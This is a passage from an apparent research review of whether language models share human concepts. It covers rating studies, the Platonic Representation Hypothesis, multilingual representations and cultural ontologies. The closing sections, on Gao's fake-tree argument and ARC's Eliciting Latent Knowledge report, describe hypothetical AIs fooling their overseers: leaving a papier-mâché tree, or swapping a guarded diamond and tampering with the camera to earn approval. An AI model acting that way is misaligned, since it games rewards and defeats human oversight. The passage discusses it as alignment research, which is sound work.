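Overall, the models' ratings explained the shared activity as well as people's ratings did, and they were about as good at predicting which listeners would understand the stories best. The pattern across the ten dimensions differed, though. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but the researchers report that the largest differences remained in animacy (how much a word concerns living, acting beings), emotion and socialness. On emotion, the later models did no better than GPT-3.5.

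The evidence behind that list is uneven, although the list appears to count against the idea that models share human values. The raters scored emotion from −6 (very negative) to +6 (very positive), and the researchers then converted the scores to the 1-to-7 scale used for the other dimensions. A neutral word such as "method" would score about 4. "Cry", which averaged −3.8, gets about 2.1, and "love" gets about 6.6. A very sad word therefore counts as having less emotion than a neutral one, so the dimension measures how pleasant a word is. The average word scored only 0.3 on the original scale, which left little variation to compare.

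The measure of overlap is also hard to interpret. The researchers divide the shared brain activity that people's ratings explain by the amount that people's ratings and a model's ratings explain together. Emotion scored lowest because the models' emotion ratings helped predict the listeners' brain activity even after the researchers had accounted for people's ratings. The models may understand emotion differently from people, or their ratings may capture something about emotion that 20 people missed when they rated words out of context. If a model were simply wrong about emotion, its ratings should not improve the prediction.

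The evidence is even weaker for socialness, where only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o added anything significant. Overlap with people's ratings grew as models became more capable. The study also relied on one speaker, whom the researchers chose from six for fluency and clean recordings. It used only the models' ratings and did not examine the activity inside them.

### Emotion and social relations

Human values depend heavily on how people feel and how they treat each other, so a model that was weak on both would be a bad sign, even if it sorted objects well. In the rating task of Chlapanis and colleagues, the models did well on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.827 on the social dimension and 0.787 on the group that covers emotion, morality and thought. Even the weakest model scored 0.58 on each. Model size made much less difference than it did for the sensory dimensions, and a model of modest size can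 already roughly reproduce what people associate with a word on the social and emotional ones.

When the models listed properties freely, they were again not especially weak on social relations. For 16 of the 21 models, the social category matched people's answers better than any other, although the correlations were still low and few answers fell into this category. The models differed most clearly from people on emotion. Someone who hears the word "art" may think of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave far fewer answers about feelings and inner states than people did, and many more that were just related words. That is plausible for a system that learned which words go together and never had a feeling to report, but the test can't show that this is the cause.

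The models do seem to contain information about emotion. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search two Gemma models for features that tracked people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, sometimes higher than the model's own answers did. Picking the best of many features inflates these figures. But when they fixed the feature for inner states at a high level, the share of answers about emotion and inner states rose by 9.4 percentage points, and the equivalent feature for social matters raised social answers by 14.7 points. Studdiford and colleagues also repeated their comparison with 213 emotion words, including "dread", "love" and "rage". The kinds of model that were closest to people on objects were also closest on emotion words, so nothing suggests that emotion words follow different rules from object words.

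The gap between rating and listing would matter most for an AI that makes decisions by itself. If someone asks an assistant whether "redundancy" has to do with feelings, it will probably answer much as people do. An AI planning a company's redundancies may never be asked, so it would take account of the staff's feelings only if it thought of them itself. Asking a model to list four properties of a noun is a crude test of this. A chat model may answer as a dictionary would, even if it would raise people's feelings at once in a conversation about losing a job. A better test would describe a decision to the model and record which considerations it raises unprompted.

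## Whether the resemblance comes from the world or from human text

Language models group everyday objects much as people do, and there are two plausible reasons. The world may divide into trees, animals and tools clearly enough that any capable learner would find those categories, as the theory of natural latents suggests. Or the models may have copied the categories from the people whose writing they learned to predict. It is hard to determine which is right by studying today's models, because the writing they learned from reflects both the world and its writers' categories.

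The two explanations lead to different predictions about a future system that might learn mostly from its own experiments instead of human text. If the concept of a tree comes from the world, such a system should keep it, and may add concepts that people lack. If the concept comes from human writing, the system has less reason to keep it once it is no longer rewarded for predicting people. The right explanation may also differ from one concept to another. A learner that had never encountered people might well separate trees from rocks, but it is hard to see why it would form the concept of marriage.

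### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known argument that the resemblance comes from the world is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that neural networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here, photographs and sentences are the shadows. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should come to treat the same things as similar.

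Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Second, a larger network can express more solutions, so it is more likely to reach the best one, if there is one. Third, although a larger network could also fit the same data in more complicated ways, they argue that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that this tendency grows with size.

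They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs that did not. It does best if the similarity it gives two observations equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

PMI(a,b) = log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Suppose oaks appear in 1% of scenes, squirrels in 2%, and both together in 0.1%. That is five times as often as expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. If every event leaves exactly one photograph and one sentence, the photographs of any two events occur together as often as the sentences about them. A learner that sees only the photographs therefore arrives at the same similarities as one that reads only the sentences.

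The proof fails when a sentence omits something or a photograph can't show something. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph. They expect two models to agree only as far as their data share information. In human text, "oak" and "squirrel" occur together when someone chose to mention both, so a language model that learned these statistics perfectly would have learned what people mention.

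Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real networks using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, then did the same for its caption with a language model. The score was the share of the ten neighbours that appeared in both lists. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 neighbours out of ten (chance gives about 0.01). They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

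### What survives correction

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for chance to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same pictures. The correction cut the correlation between linear CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but left the correlation for nearest-neighbour scores near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are.

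The nearest-neighbour score measures only local similarity, so networks might match on small groups of items but differ in the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by linking all 1,024 items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counting the links that two models' trees shared. This measure of the whole arrangement also held up after the correction, and it rose with model size much as the nearest-neighbour score did.

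Distances did worse. The researchers gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its distance:

w = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the nearest-neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its value. The last figure looks like a collapse, but at that setting a mismatch of just 1% costs a pair nearly two thirds of its weight. All three figures fit a simple pattern. If the mismatches |log(d₁/d₂)| follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average weight is τ/(τ + m), and m = 0.16 gives 86%, 38% and 6%. On this rough estimate, which ignores the correction for chance, the two models' distances typically differ by about 17%. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the researchers demanded closer agreement.

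A set of 1,024 pictures is also very small, so a picture's nearest neighbour may be nearest only because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for neighbours among as many as 15 million pictures with text. The score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the number of candidates alone doesn't explain the fall. In the paper's example, a photograph of a car is matched against a large set. Its nearest neighbour in a vision model is a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car.

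When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always held 1% of the items, agreement stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree about broad kinds of things but disagree about the details within a kind. The two earlier results used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so they may show agreement only about broad kinds.

Vision and language models might disagree about details because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having a model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into classes. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. On RSA, vision and language models still reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The remaining gap probably comes from how the two kinds of model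 organise information, not only from what the captions leave out. If fine distinctions depend on whether a model learned from pixels or from sentences, the world alone doesn't determine them, and the ones a language model draws may depend a good deal on what people write about.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether agreement keeps rising as language models improve. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, it did not. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores worse than guessing their average. On two measures closer to next-token prediction, the old trend partly continued. They did not improve the vision models along with the language models, so the vision models may be the limit.

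### Translation without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without knowing which items correspond, just as one can line up two unlabelled maps of the same coast. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole passages. They took a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different passages, and trained a network to translate between them. The network was trained to produce translations that another network could not easily tell from real embeddings, to return roughly the original when translating there and back, and to preserve similarities between passages.

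The researchers then translated new embeddings and checked whether the closest of about 8,000 candidates was the right one. The table gives the share of correct matches for four pairs of models. The translator had trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, so the tweets and medical records were new kinds of text.

| Translation | Questions, untranslated | Questions, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
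|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (both built on BERT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 (both built on BERT) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Granite (RoBERTa) to GTR (T5) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTR (T5) to E5 (BERT) | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Embeddings from GTE, Stella and E5 hardly need translating, probably because all three models are built on the same older language model, BERT. The success with Granite and GTR is more impressive, since their embeddings have nothing obvious in common before translation. The results on medical records may be weak because the models arrange specialist material differently, or only because the translator had never seen such material.

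Jha and colleagues claim a shared structure only for models with the same kind of data and the same training objective. All of their models learned from human writing, so their result would be expected whether the resemblance comes from the world or from human text. The result does show that the agreement goes beyond broad categories, at least between text models, because a translator that captured only the topic could not pick one passage out of 8,000.

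*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a related result about how vision and language models use their representations. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation mostly aligned these directions between language models and vision models. They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of a picture. The vision-language model's output then named a different object in that region but not elsewhere. This is better evidence than a similarity score that the models use their representations in similar ways. But the method starts from a list of words or labelled classes, so it can only compare the models on distinctions that people have already named.

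### Model families

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a model's origins matter more than its size to how it groups tokens. The researchers clustered the tokens in 5,000 sentences by each model's activity, then measured how closely the clusterings from two models agreed on which pairs of tokens belong together. Agreement was strong among Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and layers at similar relative depths matched. It was much weaker between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, though a faint version of the same pattern remained. The researchers chose that pair partly because the two models were trained on different data.

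This counts against a simple form of either explanation. Llama and Qwen both learned from vast amounts of human writing about the same world, so they should have similar concepts whether those come from the world or from the writing. However, the method may exaggerate the difference between the models. It typically left more than half of the tokens outside any cluster, about half of the clusters it labelled in these two models were purely grammatical, and the models divide words into tokens differently. Two models could have the same concept of a tree and still group commas and word endings differently.

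The researchers also followed one model, Tulu 3, through its post-training stages. Its agreement with the base model stayed above 0.8, higher than was typical between different models. Post-training therefore changed its clusters less than starting from different data and a different tokeniser did.

Networks can also look alike because they are built alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that CKA similarity between language models is higher before training (0.864) than after it (0.612). An untrained model has learned nothing about the world or people, so its score reflects the design that the models share, though part of it may be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues correct for. The effect of shared design fits Harwood's argument that systems end up with the same concepts because the systems are alike. The nearest-neighbour results for vision and language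 models are less open to this objection, because those networks take in different kinds of data.

### Shared data and human choices

A vision model trained only on images can't have copied its categories from sentences. But people took the photographs, usually of things they had a word for, and framed them so that one thing stood out. They rarely photograph an arbitrary half of an oak together with the air beside it. In the Wikipedia set, someone also chose each picture to illustrate a subject. A network trained on such photographs could find human categories because the photographers' choices already reflected them.

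The comparisons show signs of this influence. In the tests by Huh and colleagues, the vision models closest to language models were CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports the reverse case, a small language model trained on the texts attached to 940 million web images. With 109 million parameters, it scored 0.184 on agreement with vision models, while Qwen2.5-72B, more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. Training on text about pictures seems to bring a language model closer to vision models than a large increase in size does. The small model also used a different training method, which may explain part of the difference.

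In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) found that image models agree more about photographs that people rate as beautiful than about those they rate as ugly. This was also true of a model trained without any text. Rusnak takes this as evidence that beauty has a basis in the world, although he grants that how people take and caption pictures shapes what the models learn. A more mundane explanation is that people take and share many pictures of sunsets and follow the same conventions when they do, so the models have seen more pictures of that kind.

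Language models have an even more obvious overlap, because their developers collect much of the same web text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that today's large models can't be trained on fully independent data. It argues that vision and language data have minimal direct overlap, and that models keep their shared structure even when their image collections differ greatly. This is a good reply to the charge that the models memorised the same items, but it doesn't rule out the common influence of the people who made those items. The paper itself says that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure is an open question.

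### What would separate the two explanations

The cleanest test would train a model on data that people had not written, selected or described, then look for human categories in the model. The data might be raw readings from physical instruments, protein sequences, or games that a program plays against itself, as the chess program AlphaZero did. Researchers would still have to decide which items in the data correspond to which human words, and a poor choice could create or hide a resemblance.

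Image data can carry a human influence even when it contains no text. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours. The match from images suggests that the resemblance comes from the world, but it also reflects human vision, because ordinary cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes. An instrument that measured ultraviolet or heat would put different things close together.

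A failure to find human categories would also be hard to interpret. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that steers a car may have little in common, and a shortcut that ignores most of reality may work best for each. So a protein model without the concept of a tree would not be surprising, whether human-like categories come from the world or from human text.

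Researchers can avoid the influence of human text by training models on artificial worlds, where they define both the world and the data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained on entirely separate sets of tasks about one such world formed similar representations, which supports the claim that many tasks push learners towards the same solution. This shows that a common world can produce similar representations without human text, but a small invented world offers far fewer ways to divide things up than the real one.

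When the researchers in the same experiment added new entities to the world and trained the models further, some tasks caused a model to store the new entities apart from the map it had already formed. If large models do the same, a system could keep the concepts it shares with us but store what it learns later separately.

Models could also resemble each other without resembling people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two systems could independently arrive at the same internal distinction even if people have no adequate description of it.

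## Whose concepts a model learns from many languages and cultures

The people who wrote a model's training text don't all divide up the world in the same way. A model that adopts a human ontology must therefore adopt some group's version or combine several. How much this matters depends on how much the versions differ.

### How far word meanings differ between languages

On one view, people everywhere notice much the same objects, feelings and actions, and each language supplies labels for them, so words for dogs, rivers and feathers should mean nearly the same thing in every language. On another view, a vocabulary is a set of categories that a community has built up over time and that children learn along with the language. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested these views on 1,010 everyday meanings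 in 41 languages.

They trained separate FastText word embeddings on each language's Wikipedia. For each meaning, they found the 100 nearest words in one language and checked whether the translations of those words were similarly near in the other. In English, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). In French, "beau" is further from the translations of these words (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20). The alignment score is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, averaged over starting from each language.

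| Meaning | Average alignment between languages |
|---|---|
| Number, time and close-family words | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

Even a perfect translation would not score 1. Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using embeddings from two different collections of text, and the average score was only 0.53. Individual words ranged from 0.98 for "thirty" to 0 for "rustle". By that standard, "dog" is well aligned, and part of the low score for "feather" may be noise. The scores are also only a rough guide to how similar two words seem to people, since they correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of 201 Dutch and English translation pairs.

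Numbers and family terms probably align best because the words in each group are related in regular ways. Five stands in the same relation to ten in any language that counts in tens, and most words for close relatives differ only by sex and generation. Concrete words did not align significantly better than abstract ones, and "feather" scored lower than "sad". This seems to count against the idea that the world determines our everyday concepts, but the score reflects what people write about feathers, which can differ between communities that pick out exactly the same feathers and use them for different things. The French word "plume" also means a pen, which changes the words that appear around it without changing what counts as a feather.

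Languages aligned better when their speakers had similar cultures, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits, even after controlling for shared history and geographic distance. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment between languages. The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, time, and animals. It was not statistically significant for words about emotion and thought, so this study provides no evidence that cultures with different customs have correspondingly different emotion words.

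In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis et al. (2023) found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones, though all meanings vary with cultural distance. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays that 38,500 speakers of those languages wrote for a language test. If people organise English words partly according to their first language, English text contains more than one ontology, and the question of whose concepts a model learns also applies to models trained only on English.

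### Shared, English-centred or separate concepts

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes three ways a model might handle several languages. The model might have a shared space, where "flower", "fleur" and the Chinese 花 lead to one representation that isn't specific to any language. It might have an English-centred space, where it turns every input into something close to English and translates the result back at the end. Or it might have separate spaces and process French with French concepts and Chinese with Chinese ones. A model would most simply preserve each community's categories by using separate spaces, and would most easily lose them by using an English-centred one.

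*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of English in the internal processing of Meta's Llama-2 models. About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English. Only 0.13% was Chinese, though that still came to 2.6 billion tokens. The study used the logit lens, which takes the final step of a language model, where activity is turned into probabilities for the next token, and applies it to an earlier layer. This shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

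In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate "fleur". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens gave no sensible word for the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70 it gave the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word replaced it only in the last ten layers. The researchers saw a similar intermediate stage in English when the target language was German, French or Russian.

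They did not conclude that the model translates into English. Much of the activity in the middle layers pointed in directions that have no bearing on the next token, and the lens can't detect those. They suggest instead that the middle layers hold abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The lens can also make a slight lean look overwhelming. It gives each token a score z, and the odds between two tokens are

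P(flower) / P(花) = exp(z_flower − z_花).

If one word scores 20 and the Chinese word scores 17, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of the first, though the activity matches the Chinese word nearly as well. The lens can only give words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept that belonged to no language would still come out as the nearest word.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a model's dominant language by comparing two English-dominated models with Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese, and BLOOM, which learned from a fairly balanced mixture. When the English-dominated models read Chinese, their middle layers were closest to English tokens. When Baichuan-2 read English, its middle layers were closest to Chinese tokens. BLOOM's middle layers were not clearly closest to any language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without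 an obvious meaning. But in all four models, including BLOOM, an English sentence and its Chinese translation produced more similar activity than two unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. A model can therefore have a space shared across languages that no single language dominates.

Wu and colleagues also found that models use the shared space. They pushed the activity of Llama-3 along the difference between the English words "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words did. In another test, they used English number words to push a model's activity from "three" towards "two" as it completed "4=1+". At the best strength, the model wrote "2+1" in more than 90% of such cases, which kept the sum correct.

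Schut and colleagues take a stronger view, that models make their main decisions about meaning in something close to English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked, word by word, whether the English equivalent showed up in earlier layers. Nouns and verbs often passed through English. In two of the models, Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, words such as "the" and "of" rarely did. For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English fell steadily as the number of training languages rose:

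| Model | Languages in training | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Schut and colleagues got different steering results from Wu and colleagues. To get a model to write about a given topic in Dutch, for example, pushing its activity along a direction computed from English sentences worked better than using one computed from Dutch sentences. They argue that in a universal space, every language should work about equally well. But Wu and colleagues were trying to change the mood, while Schut and colleagues were trying to make a particular word appear. English directions may also work better only because the models have read far more English and represent most topics more sharply in it. That would still be an advantage for English speakers, but it wouldn't mean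 that English concepts had replaced Dutch ones.

Another experiment by Schut and colleagues points towards a core shared across languages. They mixed each model's activity for "the capital of Canada" with its activity for the Dutch equivalent. The models still mostly named the right city, so the fact and the language seem to be partly separable. However, the models tended to answer in English.

The evidence from Claude, which Anthropic describes as fluent in dozens of languages, is similar. Anthropic's researchers traced its circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both language-specific and language-independent circuits, and that the language-independent ones are more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. The programmer Simon Willison points out in a commentary, *Tracing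 the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), that the same prompt in three languages goes through similar circuits.

### Varying the mixture of languages

Comparing finished models is an imperfect test, because they differ in much more than their mixture of languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, therefore trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% down to an equal 20%, and one further model had no English at all. They then extracted features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages:

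H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5,

where p_l is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language l. A feature that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, and one that responds only to German scores 0. If it responds equally to French and German and to nothing else, it scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output. This happened with every mixture, including the one with no English, where the score peaked around layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space comes from the models' architecture and doesn't need a dominant language. Depth seems to matter, because their four-layer models didn't show the pattern.

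Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing between languages depends on training. They took 5,000 English sentences with Mandarin translations, measured how much the two sentences in each pair activated the same clusters of tokens, and subtracted the overlap between sentences paired at random. The remainder averaged 0.001 for GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, 0.024 for Llama 3.1, and between 0.039 and 0.049 for three Qwen3 models. These results are compatible with the first set, although the conclusions look opposite. Harrasse and colleagues trained every model on large amounts of text in each of its languages, whereas GPT-2's training data contained hardly any Mandarin. A model has to be trained on two languages before it can represent them in one space, and the architecture then seems to favour doing so.

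The smallest of the three Qwen3 models scored highest, which gives little support to the idea that sharing keeps growing with ability. The scores are also small. In the 8-billion-parameter model, translations overlapped by 0.244 and unrelated sentences by 0.201, so most of the overlap did not depend on a sentence's particular meaning. Some of it may come from punctuation and sentence structure.

These studies are strong evidence against a separate space for each language. Whether the space is shared or English-centred looks more like a matter of degree, which depends on the mix of languages in the training data. But the studies don't show whose version of a concept the shared space contains. Harrasse and colleagues give a high score to a feature that responds to "beautiful" in English and "beau" in French, whether its boundary follows English usage, French usage or something in between.

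The words in these experiments also make the question hard to answer. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words with a one-token English translation, and Harrasse and colleagues looked at seasons, weekdays and opposites. People's concepts of a flower or a Wednesday differ so little between languages that an English-centred model and a neutral one would behave alike. Thompson and colleagues mention a more useful pair, the English "impressed", which is plainly positive, and its usual Italian translation, "impressionato", which is less so. Researchers could give a model Italian sentences containing "impressionato" and check whether it represents them internally as compliments. Wendler and colleagues suggest work in this direction, since the same concept may carry different emotional weight in different languages.

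One result hints that a concept particular to one language can survive. In the balanced model Harrasse and colleagues trained, features connected the Arabic word "qalb" (heart) with its older sense of change or transformation, a link the English word lacks. The model may have picked this up from spelling, though, because Arabic words built on the same root share their consonants.

### What chatbots take a person to be

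Researchers often study the cultural content of models by giving them questions from opinion surveys and seeing which country's answers theirs most resemble. This comparison can miss differences in ontology, because all the available answers may rely on the same categories. For example, respondents can agree or disagree that people should put their families before themselves, but both answers treat a person as a unit whose interests are separate from the family's. Which country a model most resembles could also depend on whether it picks from a scale or answers freely, since Chlapanis and colleagues found that models rated words much as people do but listed quite different properties for them.

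In the study that Stanford HAI describes, Haghighi and others examined these underlying categories directly by putting 14 questions to four chatbots of the time (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard). When asked what a human is, some chatbots said that no single answer is accepted across all cultures, but every definition they gave treated humans as biological individuals. Bard described people as "interconnected beings" only after a prompt about non-Western philosophies. The chatbots also divided Western thought into individualist, humanist and rationalist schools, but grouped the thought of whole continents under headings such as "African ontologies".

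Naming a culture in a prompt can change the details of a model's output without changing the ontology behind it. When Haghighi was trying to get ChatGPT to draw a tree with roots, she told it that she was from Iran. It drew a tree with stereotyped Iranian patterns in a desert, still without roots.

The researchers argue that developers build in such assumptions at every stage, and that aligning a model with the right values can't remove them. One of their examples is Generative Agents, an experiment with 25 simulated characters in a small virtual world. The system ranks each character's memories partly by importance, which a language model scores. Breakfast alone in one's room gets a low score, and a romantic break-up gets a high one. A developer could check every value the characters hold without noticing that the ranking reflects a view about which parts of a life matter.

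This is a good argument that ontology needs its own tests, but the evidence about where models stand is weak. The chatbots are several generations old, and the article reports no answers from people to the same questions, so we can't tell how many people would also have begun with biology. The pictures are weak evidence too, since photographs of trees rarely show roots. The researchers say that current designs have no way to bring out the other perspectives in their training data, but adding one sentence, that everything in the world is connected, was enough to produce the roots. The problem they found is mostly that models default to one perspective and users don't know which sentence to add to get another.

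### Which people "human values" refers to

If a model averaged the ontologies of everyone whose writing it learned from, it would express "human values" in concepts that perhaps nobody holds. In the embeddings of Thompson and colleagues, the similarity between "beautiful" and "colourful" is 0.55 in English and 0.22 in French, so an equal average is about 0.39. If the model instead weighted the languages by how much text it had read, with nine English passages for every French one, the average would be about 0.52, close to the English value. Averaging may not even produce a usable concept if Wentworth is right that natural concepts are roughly discrete, because there may be nothing sensible halfway between a person as an individual and a person as a point in a network of relationships.

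If one ontology dominates, a model would represent everyone's values in the categories of the people who wrote most of the text. That may do little harm where meanings align well across languages, as they do for close family and numbers. Where they don't, the pointers problem recurs between groups of people, because the model would map some people's concepts to the nearest ones in someone else's terms. Users would find this hard to notice if the answers still looked fluent and respectful in every language, as they could.

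Next-token prediction seems most likely to reward a switchable ontology, where the model uses different concepts for different people. The language of a passage is obvious from its first few words, so a model that has a common concept of beauty plus a French adjustment can predict French text better than one with only the average. Consistent with this, Schut and colleagues found that the directions for a given topic were fairly similar in different languages, but part of each was specific to its language.

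But language is a crude signal of culture, as the Iranian tree shows, and a user who writes in English may not think in the categories most common in English text. Researchers can put the same moral dilemma to a model in many languages and see whether its answers shift, but they would learn less about differences among people who share a language.

A model that can represent the concepts of several cultures also needs someone to give it a rule for choosing between them, and "act on human values" doesn't supply one. Suppose a hospital assistant must decide whom to tell about a patient's illness. If it takes the patient to be an individual, the news belongs to the patient, but if it takes the patient to be part of a family, keeping the news from the family may be wrong. An AI that only follows instructions, a kind Carlsmith considers less demanding, has an easier task because it can try to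 use the concepts of the person instructing it. But it still has to recognise, without being told, when that person's concepts differ from its default.

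## Whether the same words pick out the same things

A model can handle a person's language and culture well and still differ from that person about which things a word picks out. Most comparisons so far use cases that people can judge, and two concepts that match on all of those cases may differ on others.

### The fake tree

In *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao starts from how a person decides whether something is a tree. The brain runs some procedure on what the eyes take in, and a good enough fake will be judged a tree. A model predicts people better if it learns this procedure, including its mistakes, because someone who walks past a convincing fake will write "tree".

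But people mean more by "tree" than whatever they judge to be a tree. If someone shows us that the fig in a hotel lobby is plastic, we say we were wrong. Gao suggests that we are aiming for the judgment we would reach if we kept improving our test, for example by studying biology. That process might never settle, or might settle on the wrong answer, so "actually a tree" may not be well defined. Even if it is, Gao argues, it is much less useful for predicting people's behavior than the procedure they actually use.

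This seems right about fakes that nobody discovers, but people discover many fakes and write about them. Some phone masts are disguised as pines, and a traveller who admires a pine in one paragraph may touch its metal trunk in the next. To predict the whole story, a model has to track both what the traveller believes and what is there. A fact can also affect what people write before anyone knows it, as with the letters from the towns with lead pipes. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a concept of real trees, but only insofar as the difference between real and fake trees eventually affects what someone writes.

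Gao's remaining hope is that "actually a tree" is easy to reach from whatever concepts the model uses to make its own best guesses about the world, perhaps because some abstractions are universal. But Gao expects those concepts to become less like ours as models become more capable.

### Asking in plain language

Gao argues that telling the model we mean real trees only moves the problem, because the model has to interpret "a real tree, not a fake" too. If it does so by predicting how people use those words, it will look for things that people would accept as real trees. A stricter description makes the imagined human judge stricter, but a good enough fake could still fool them.

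Understanding the question also doesn't guarantee an answer. Gao imagines someone in a room with a computer that predicts what a camera will record by simulating every molecule. The person knows exactly what we mean by a tree, but still has to work out which simulated molecules make up a tree. A model could be in the same position if its training never required it to connect its best predictions with our words.

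One reader expected this problem to disappear once people reward models for acting in the world, because a model that learns to cut down trees on request would have to connect the word "tree" with actual trees. Gao answered that the person giving the reward is no harder to fool than before, so a model could cut down the tree and leave a papier-mâché one in its place. Such training would still correct many ordinary mistakes, since most wrong actions are easy to notice.

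Another reader suggested that the foolable concept may be good enough for an honest assistant that accepts correction and doesn't optimise very hard. Gao found this plausible. The argument was against the claim that a superhuman system will turn out well simply because human concepts exist somewhere inside it.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), made the problem more precise. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the AI carries out whichever actions lead to a video they like. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

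The predictor must contain some information about the tampering, or it could not predict the video correctly. The researchers want to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal activity. They can train the reporter only on situations that people understand well enough to label.

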